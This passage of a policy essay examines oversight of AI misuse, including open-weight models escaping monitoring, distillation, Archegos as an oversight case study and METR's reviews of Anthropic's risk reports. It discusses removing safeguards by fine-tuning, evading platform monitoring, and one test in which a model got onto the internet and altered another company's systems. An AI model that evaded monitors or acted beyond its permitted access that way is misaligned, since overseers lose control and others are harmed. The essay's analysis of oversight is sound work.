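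Privacy is the other main reason developers gave Mozilla, and it is much harder to distinguish from a wish to escape monitoring. A hospital protecting its patients and a criminal afraid of investigators both want nobody else to read their requests. Surveys help little, since the criminal will not answer honestly. Where the model runs is slightly better evidence. Someone who only wants a low price can use a hosting company, while someone who wants secrecy, for good or bad reasons, has a motive to run the model on their own hardware. Gateway data cannot show how many people do that.

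### Evidence of harmful use

The clearest documented harm from open weights is the creation of sexual abuse images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were making these images with openly released image models on their own computers.

There are fewer known cases with language models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands to run on infected computers, and linked it to a Russian state hacking group. Although the model was open-weight, the malware reached it through Hugging Face's API, so a company could still observe the traffic and cut it off.

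The release of GLM-5.3 tested the fear that open models would cause a wave of cyberattacks. More than a month after its weights were released, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still saw little public evidence that much had changed. At the end of October, after a series of critical software flaws had been disclosed, he largely stood by this view but admitted that he was nervous about it. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, offers an explanation. Criminals already use AI to write better phishing messages and clone websites, but exploiting old, unrepaired flaws still works so well that they have little need to look for new ones. If he is right, attacks could increase once defenders have repaired the old flaws.

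The lack of cases also partly reflects who keeps records. The victim of a break-in can study the attacker's code but usually cannot tell which model wrote it. The public knows about the French speaker's attacks on political parties because Anthropic had logs and chose to publish what it found. If the same person had run a model on their own computer, investigators might have found the attacks without learning that AI was involved. Counting published cases would therefore make hosted models look more dangerous even if criminals used open-weight models more often.

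### Whether restrictions drive people out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe. Many countries cannot train or host frontier models, so they depend on open weights. If governments restrict them without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where overseers will see less of what they do. He would therefore allow open weights and build controls into the chips that run them.

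Gomes has good evidence for his first premise. According to the research he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the necessary chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Many countries would lose something if open-weight models disappeared, though some of their users would presumably pay for hosted models.

His evidence that restrictions push people out of sight is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Some buyers will evidently break the law to get scarce technology, and a file of model weights is much easier to smuggle than a chip. But these buyers wanted computing power, so the case is not evidence of how AI users respond to limits on models.

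Gomes also points to the more than two million public models on Hugging Face. That number includes many small adaptations of other models, and it grew while people were free to download them. It shows that open models are popular, but not that restrictions elsewhere drove people to them.

His third piece of evidence is a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used banned public AI tools. This shows that people get around bans. But many public AI tools run on the provider's servers, so an employee who pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account escapes the employer's monitoring but not OpenAI's.

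Whether a restriction reduces what overseers can see depends on where people ran models before it. Overseers already cannot see what someone does with a model at home. If a restriction leads that person to a hosted model, overseers see more, and if it leads to an illegal copy, they see no less. Visibility falls only when people leave a monitored service, such as a hosting company that has to drop an open model.

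Gomes is right that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from hosted models too. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. But a provider can inspect the examples and refuse to train on them, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

His remedy would have chips log training runs above a certain size, tie the most capable models to approved machines and report regularly on their compliance. But he himself stresses that removing a model's safeguards takes a negligible amount of computing, so the most dangerous changes would probably fall below the logging threshold. Older chips without the controls would also stay in use for years. His more practical suggestion is to pair any restriction with subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, which would give a clinic in a poor country a reason to keep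 using AI that can be monitored.

### When stricter monitoring finds fewer people

The worry about driving people out of sight applies more directly to hosted models. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who use AI to cause harm, 80 use monitored platforms and 20 run their own models. The platforms detect half of the 80, or 40 people. When they tighten their monitoring, 30 people leave, and the platforms detect 70% of the remaining 50, or 35 people. The worry is justified in this case because stricter monitoring detects fewer people overall.

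| Harmful users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detected on a monitored platform | 40 | 35 |
| Undetected on a monitored platform | 40 | 15 |
| Outside | 20 | 50 |

Monitoring has improved, yet it finds fewer people. To detect 40 people at the new rate, the platforms need this many to stay:

40 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 57

The platforms detect more people than before if 22 people leave, but fewer if 23 do. More generally, if the detection rate rises from *d*₁ to *d*₂, the platforms detect more people as long as the share who leave is below 1 − *d*₁ ÷ *d*₂, or about 29% here.

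Finding fewer people does not necessarily mean more harm, because those who leave have to use a weaker model. Suppose that detection stops a user completely, that each undetected user on a platform does one unit of harm, and that each user outside does *w* units. The total is 40 + 20*w* before the change and 15 + 50*w* after it. Stricter monitoring therefore reduces harm if:

*w* < 25 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.83

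If a user outside the platforms can do only half as much harm as a user on them (*w* = 0.5), total harm falls from 50 to 40, even though the platforms detect five fewer people. If *w* is 0.9, total harm rises from 58 to 60.

The value of *w* depends on the task. A small open model writes a phishing email about as well as a frontier model, so *w* is close to 1 and driving fraudsters off monitored platforms achieves little. For finding new flaws in well-defended software, *w* may be much lower. For any given task, *w* rises as open models catch up, so pushing people onto weaker models helps only temporarily. When these users leave, the platforms also lose the chance to spot new methods early.

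No public data show how many harmful users leave when monitoring tightens. Customers of the platform behind the chikungunya application returned to Claude after the bans, which suggests that they valued the better model, but the platform's developers also had a competitor's model ready.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can move an ability out of a monitored channel even if every user stays on it. A developer sends a strong hosted model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones, all without needing the original weights. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, people can use that model unmonitored to do much of what the hosted model could do.

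A model trained on another model's answers is usually an incomplete copy, since its developer can learn only from the answers it receives. A provider that blocks answers about dangerous viruses also keeps them out of the copy. General programming skill, which carries over to hacking, is much harder to protect because honest customers constantly ask for programming help.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities in this way, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account would have done little to prevent this copying.

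In response to the accusations, some American officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, until Nvidia and other companies led a campaign against the idea, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). It is still unclear how much the accused companies gained from distillation. They also have skilled researchers and large computers of their own, so nobody can say how much longer the three-month lag would be without it.

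Distillation also gives governments and providers a reason to restrict hosted access. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to ask whether an API open to all customers exposes models to copying, and to find the companies' answers unsatisfying. Stricter identity checks would make copying harder, but they would also turn away some honest customers, who might then choose an open-weight model.

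### Checks on the outside route

Companies that rent out computing power could verify who their customers are, as banks do. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American rules alone would therefore reach most of that capacity.

These checks work better for large projects than small ones. A supplier would notice a customer who rented thousands of chips to train a model, and might ask why. The attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, and a bill that small would not stand out. Since the supplier generally cannot see what customers ask a model to do, its records would mostly help police who already have a suspect.

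A government could cover more of the use that matters by requiring hosting companies to verify customers, keep logs and report serious misuse, whichever company developed the model. Judging by the gateway figures, these duties would probably bring much open-weight use under supervision. They would cover a smaller share of harmful use, because the people with the most to hide are the most likely to run a model themselves.

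MacCarthy would go further and ban open-weight models that fail a safety review. He argues that the government could enforce a ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, and that it would push dangerous models onto the dark web, away from ordinary users. He answers the objection that criminals would download them anyway by arguing that gun bans face the same objection but have improved public safety. This answer is reasonable for criminals with little skill but weaker for organised groups, because a gun dealer needs a separate gun for each buyer, while one leaked file can supply everyone. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies, and wants the United States and China to cooperate against the most dangerous models.

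A ban of this kind depends on a review, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the secret American framework for early government access reportedly leaves out open models. MacCarthy considers the exemption illogical, and he has a strong case, since nobody can recall published weights if a danger comes to light later. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which apparently would have exempted that model from review.

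A review of open weights has to come before release to be of much use. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the American testing body, completed its assessment on 8 July. By then people had been able to download the model for 22 days, so the results could warn defenders but not affect the decision to release it. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 allowed two weeks for testing before the weights came out, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

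China has more influence than the United States over which open models are released next. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft rules cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign use through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

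The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect existing copies of GLM-5.3. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, which suggests that the Chinese government wants most releases to continue. If the final rules keep that process, officials could block a dangerous model before its developer published the weights, after which no government could make them private again.

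## Whether oversight improved

A regulator can hold an accurate record of a dangerous position and still fail to prevent the loss. Better oversight takes more than better data, because five things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone collects data on the activity.
2. The people who need the data can get it and make sense of it.
3. Someone recognises a danger.
4. Someone with authority acts in time.
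5. The action reduces harm.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chance of preventing a given harm is the product of all five. Suppose four of the links each work 90% of the time, but an authority acts in time in only 10% of cases. The chance of preventing the harm is then:

0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 6.6%

Perfect data collection would raise this to only 7.3%, while an authority that acted in time in half of all cases would raise it to 33%. Trade reporting mainly strengthened the first two links. The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 is a good test of the other links.

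### How Archegos built its position

Archegos began in 2001 as an American hedge fund called Tiger Asia. In 2012 it settled an insider-trading case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It then returned its outside investors' money and became a family office, a firm that manages a wealthy family's fortune. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) explains that hedge funds have to tell US regulators about their strategies and positions, but family offices do not. The firm's net assets grew from about $500 million to almost $10 billion by the end of 2020, despite falls of 53% in 2017 and 44% in 2019.

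Archegos bet on a few companies' shares, mostly through total return swaps. Suppose it and a bank agree on a $10 million swap on one company's shares, and Archegos deposits $1.5 million of initial margin. If the shares rise by 10%, the bank pays Archegos $1 million, and if they fall by 10%, Archegos pays the bank $1 million. The bank buys $10 million of the shares to cover itself, so it runs little risk as long as Archegos pays. With swaps like these, Archegos built up exposure of around six times its capital.

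Archegos's swaps were uncleared, and each bank knew only about its own swaps with the firm. US investors must disclose a stake of more than 5% in a company, but the rule did not count swaps. According to an SEC complaint that ESMA cites, Archegos held more than half of the shares in five companies by the end of March 2021, through swaps and direct purchases.

When Archegos added to a swap, its bank bought more of the shares, which helped raise their price. The swap then gained value, so the bank owed Archegos more variation margin, which gave the firm more money to bet with.

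This reversed on 22 March, when the price of one of the shares fell by nearly 7% and kept falling. Archegos could not meet its margin calls and defaulted on 26 March. The banks sold the shares they held against its swaps, and two of the stocks fell by more than 27% that day. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion. ESMA found no threat to the wider financial system, because markets were otherwise calm and the banks had enough capital.

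### The build-up in European records

Banks in the EU had reported their swaps with Archegos to trade repositories, because EU rules cover every type of derivative. More than a year after the default, ESMA used these reports to reconstruct what had happened.

The notional amount of the swaps rose by about 180% during 2020 and then by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. By 26 February, five stocks made up 80% of the firm's long exposure (its bets that prices would rise). Its bets against broad market indices would have paid out if share prices fell generally, but they gave little protection if those five stocks fell on their own.

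One stock, which ESMA calls stock A, shows how quickly the danger grew. Archegos first agreed a swap on it in August 2020 and had ten times as much exposure by late January. By 17 March it had about four times as much again, and the share price had risen 80% in about six weeks. A week before the default, the swaps reported in the EU covered more than 3% of stock A's freely traded shares, almost twice the average daily trading volume.

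These figures cover only part of the portfolio. Archegos had done most of its reported business with British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of 2020, when Britain left the single market. Its recorded exposure therefore dropped in early 2021 even as the danger grew. The 365% rise covers only EU counterparties, so the whole portfolio may have grown at a different rate.

### Why nobody stopped it

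In the United States, the swaps Archegos used were not yet being reported to repositories when it failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC authority over swaps on broad share indices and the SEC authority over swaps on single companies, the kind Archegos used. The CFTC had repositories working by 2012. Clarus' *Archegos, Trade Repositories and Initial Margin* traces the SEC's delay. The SEC adopted a final rule in 2015, and two companies applied to run repositories in 2016, but both withdrew in 2018. They applied again in early 2021, and reporting began on 8 November, more than seven months after Archegos failed.

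No authority supervised Archegos as a fund or had a record of all its swaps. EU authorities had reports from EU banks, British authorities oversaw the banks in London, and each bank's supervisor could question that bank about a large client.

The banks could have protected themselves without a regulator by asking clients for a larger deposit, or margin. ESMA cites Credit Suisse's inquiry, which found that the bank's average initial margin on these swaps had fallen from 20% to 7.5% in 2019. Some banks also fixed the amount of margin when a swap began, so if the share price then doubled, margin that had covered 20% of the position covered only 10%.

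Shares in ViacomCBS, one of the companies involved, fell from $100 on 22 March to $70 on 24 March and $48 on 26 March, according to Clarus. The table uses these prices to estimate a bank's loss on a $100 million swap if Archegos had paid nothing after 22 March.

| Initial margin | Loss if the bank sold on 24 March | Loss if it sold on 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | $22.5 million | $44.5 million |
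| 20% | $10 million | $32 million |
| 28% | $2 million | $24 million |

The highest of these rates is roughly what the industry's standard formula would have required for such a stock. Margin at that rate would almost have covered the losses of a bank that sold quickly, but not those of a bank that waited two more days. The margin rules for uncleared trades did not yet apply to Archegos, because until September 2022 they were limited to firms with more than $50 billion of derivatives.

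Even careful banks would have underestimated the danger, because Archegos had similar positions at several of them. The industry formula raises margin for an unusually large position by the square root of its size divided by a threshold. For shares in large companies the threshold is about $3 billion, so a client with $12 billion of swaps on one company at a single bank would pay extra:

√(12 ÷ 3) = 2 times the normal margin

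If the client spread the same swaps evenly over four banks, each would see $3 billion and charge nothing extra. Clarus thought the threshold was far too high anyway for the stocks Archegos held. ESMA doubts that these extra charges would have captured the full risk unless each bank had known about Archegos's positions elsewhere.

### Whether a warning would have come in time

ESMA concludes that regulators can use this kind of data to monitor concentrated bets. The risk managers interviewed for *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* doubted that it would prevent another Archegos. Only supervisors could see the reports on individual clients, not the banks, which could have raised margin at once.

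Clarus also doubts that the SEC would have spotted the danger by early March, even with a working repository. SEC staff would have had to find one client's swaps in a huge volume of trades while prices were moving quickly, then decide which banks to question. ESMA already knew which firm to look up. A fairer test would apply ESMA's measures to every client in the data and count how many harmless ones look equally alarming.

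Acting on a warning would also have taken time. According to ESMA's figures, the swaps on stock A were equivalent to almost two days' normal trading. If the banks could sell a tenth of a normal day's volume each day without moving the price, they would have needed nearly 20 trading days, or about four weeks, to get out. A supervisor who noticed the position in late February might just have had time to arrange an orderly exit. By mid-March, ordering the banks to sell could have caused the collapse.

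Clarus has more confidence in publication. If the swaps had appeared in a public feed without names, some of the thousands of firms that trade US shares would probably have noticed the unusual volume, and word would have reached the banks. Clarus sells tools for analysing such data, so it has a commercial interest in favouring publication, but publication would at least have got the information to people who could act on it. The drawback, described earlier, is that dealers get worse prices when rivals can see their large trades.

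### What the reform improved

Archegos exposed gaps in the reform, and regulators have since closed some of them. US banks now report swaps on single companies. Since September 2022, the margin rules have covered firms with more than $8 billion of derivatives, a group that would have included Archegos. The Basel Committee and IOSCO reviewed those rules in December 2025. They found no evidence of material problems and proposed no changes, according to Mondo Visione, a financial news service. But ESMA points out that the standard 15% deposit for share swaps still lets a client bet about six times its capital.

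The growth in collateral is the clearest improvement. Large firms held more than half a trillion dollars of initial margin on uncleared derivatives at the end of 2025 (see the section on clearing reform). But margin works even if nobody recognises a danger, since a $28 million deposit covers $28 million of losses whether or not a supervisor has read any reports. The growth in margin is therefore evidence that the reform made the market safer, but only weak evidence that it made overseers better at spotting trouble.

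Regulators' behaviour during later market stress is more relevant to overseers. EU authorities used derivatives reports almost daily during the energy crisis, which suggests that the data had become usable despite its errors. It is much less clear whether any authority used the data to prevent a default.

The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the reform as a whole. It describes the derivatives reforms as largely complete, and the remaining gaps are mostly in countries that account for little of the market. It finds that the reforms greatly advanced clearing but did less for the use of repository data. Legal barriers still make it hard for authorities to share that data across borders, ten years after the FSB first examined the problem. No additional members had adopted comprehensive reporting rules in the previous five years. The review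 found more serious unevenness in other reforms, including bank capital standards and rules for investment funds.

### Why the absence of a crisis proves little

No repeat of 2008 has occurred since the first clearing mandates, but serious crises are rare enough that a quiet period is weak evidence. Suppose that without reform there would be a 5% chance of a major derivatives crisis each year, and that a successful reform would halve it. The chances of getting through 13 years without a crisis are:

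Without successful reform: 0.95¹³ ≈ 51%

With successful reform: 0.975¹³ ≈ 72%

Someone who began by thinking success and failure equally likely should now put the chance of success at 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.51), or about 58%. On these assumptions, it would take more than a century without a crisis to raise that to 95%.

Other changes weaken the evidence further. Banks hold more capital than they did in 2008, which is partly why they survived their losses on Archegos. Governments and central banks have also intervened when markets came under strain. Randal Quarles, who chaired the FSB review, suggests judging the reforms by how often authorities have to take such extraordinary measures. The record is mixed by that standard. Central banks intervened in March 2020, and the Bank of England bought government bonds in September 2022 when many funds used by British pension schemes struggled to meet collateral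 calls. Both episodes involved much more than derivatives, so the effect of clearing is hard to isolate there too.

### Applying the test to hosted AI

A provider of hosted AI has both the data and the power to act on it, so it can block an answer within seconds. This is one advantage over the market in which Archegos traded, where supervisors had some of the data but banks had most of the power to act.

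The first two links still have gaps, including models running at home and conversations under zero-retention terms. Monitoring can also fail without the provider knowing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. Anthropic then rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons higher than before, though still low. Regulators can compare two reports of the same swap, but no outsider could have found this gap by comparing records.

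Providers recognise and act on some dangers. They closed accounts in every campaign described earlier, though often after weeks or months. The last step, whether acting prevented harm, is the hardest to confirm. Anthropic's bans interrupted the chikungunya platform, but its operator returned within days, and nobody knows what the work would have led to. Unlike a bank, which can count its losses, a provider that stops an attack early never learns how much damage it prevented.

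Governments can act quickly too, as the Commerce Department did when it forced the withdrawal of Fable 5. But speed helps only if the overseer has recognised a real danger. The evidence of danger in this case was disputed, so the order may have reduced harm very little.

A provider also judges itself. It decides which risks to look for, how to rate them and what to publish, while other people bear most of the harm if it is too optimistic. Outsiders therefore need a way to check its conclusions.

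### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* in August 2026, covering models from February to July. It then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, review part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. That danger differs from misuse by customers, but the review is a rare case of an outsider checking a provider's private evidence.

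METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That is less reassuring than good safeguards would have been, because capabilities keep growing. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

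METR could read some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still has to rely on METR's opinion of how serious the examples were.

The review was also limited. METR described it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto can do harm if reviewers soften their criticism or a company engages only friendly reviewers.

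METR had more access for its second review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report, which gave different impressions here too. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

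Outside review can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, found one of its conclusions unsupported and said it expected the company to revise the public version. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese news outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, Anthropic has since October given six METR staff roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto what they publish about risk.

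*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that even METR does not provide real oversight. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR's published criticisms count against the idea that it just serves the company, but Gyges is right about authority. A bank examiner can report a problem to an agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act.

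Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. If so, even an auditor with strong powers would achieve little until people agree on how to recognise the danger. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other companies can copy methods that work and outside scientists can judge the investigators too. She accepts that some evidence must stay private to protect trade secrets.

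### Federal demands and outside evaluators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has authority that METR lacks. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, which Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand reportedly runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

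The FTC could use these demands to obtain records that a company would not publish voluntarily. But the inquiry came after a series of safety incidents, and it concerns possible unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The FTC might have a case against a provider that promised customers it monitored for dangerous biology and did not, but without such a promise the case would be harder, even if the danger to the public were the same. The agency has not yet accused either company of breaking the law.

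Outside evaluators could look for problems before an incident. In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of these evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would work inside the company, as some bank supervisors do at the banks they oversee, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its competitors, and METR's access since October puts the commitment into practice.

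The companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. Someone must set a time limit, such as a day, before an auditor can check whether a provider reviews flagged conversations on time. The value of the audits will also depend on whether auditors can see withheld evidence and publish their criticisms without losing their contracts. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results could leave.

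### A regulator run by the industry

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) wants to make standards binding by copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms. Membership is compulsory, industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, and the SEC must approve its rules. FINRA can fine firms or bar them from the business, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

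In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argues that the FINRA model suits AI because companies know much more about their systems than governments do. A company that spends more on safety also loses ground to rivals that do not, and common rules would remove that disadvantage. The body could also pay engineers around $1 million a year, which a government agency normally cannot. Thomas reports that by late July 2026 Google had endorsed the model and the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

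In his design, any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join the body. The body's staff would examine the company's training and monitoring, and models would have to pass safety tests before release. A government supervisor could ask the body to write a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The supervisor could also enforce rules directly against companies. These powers would strengthen the fourth link in the chain, because somebody would have a legal duty to act on what examiners found.

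The main objection is capture, meaning that the companies would come to control their own regulator. FINRA's history gives some reason to worry. In the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, academics found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price steps, which kept their profit on each trade high. The industry's own regulator had not stopped them, and the SEC later required more board seats for the public. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical securities firm.

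Thomas replies that every form of regulation can be captured, and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. His design would move some of that influence into a public process and give independent members a majority on the board. Companies would also want the body to scrutinise their rivals. He adds that the body would have so few members that the public and the supervisor could watch each one more closely than they can watch thousands of brokers.

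The last two arguments work best when companies' interests differ. If only one company breaks a rule, many of its rivals would support the rule. But all the companies might resist a rule that burdened every one of them, such as a requirement to keep logs for longer or to publish how much misuse they miss, and outsiders need those rules most.

A majority of independent members is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, so if the industry members vote together, they need only two public members to win a vote. In Thomas's plan, new independent members would also need the support of most industry members, so that companies respect them. This would let companies keep out their toughest critics.

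Congress could reduce that risk by letting the supervisor appoint the independent members. Thomas resists this because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so government appointees might serve the administration. After the events of June 2026, AI companies have good reason to share that concern. A panel drawn from several outside bodies, such as universities and consumer groups, could appoint the members without giving either side a veto. Thomas suggests something similar for choosing the first board.
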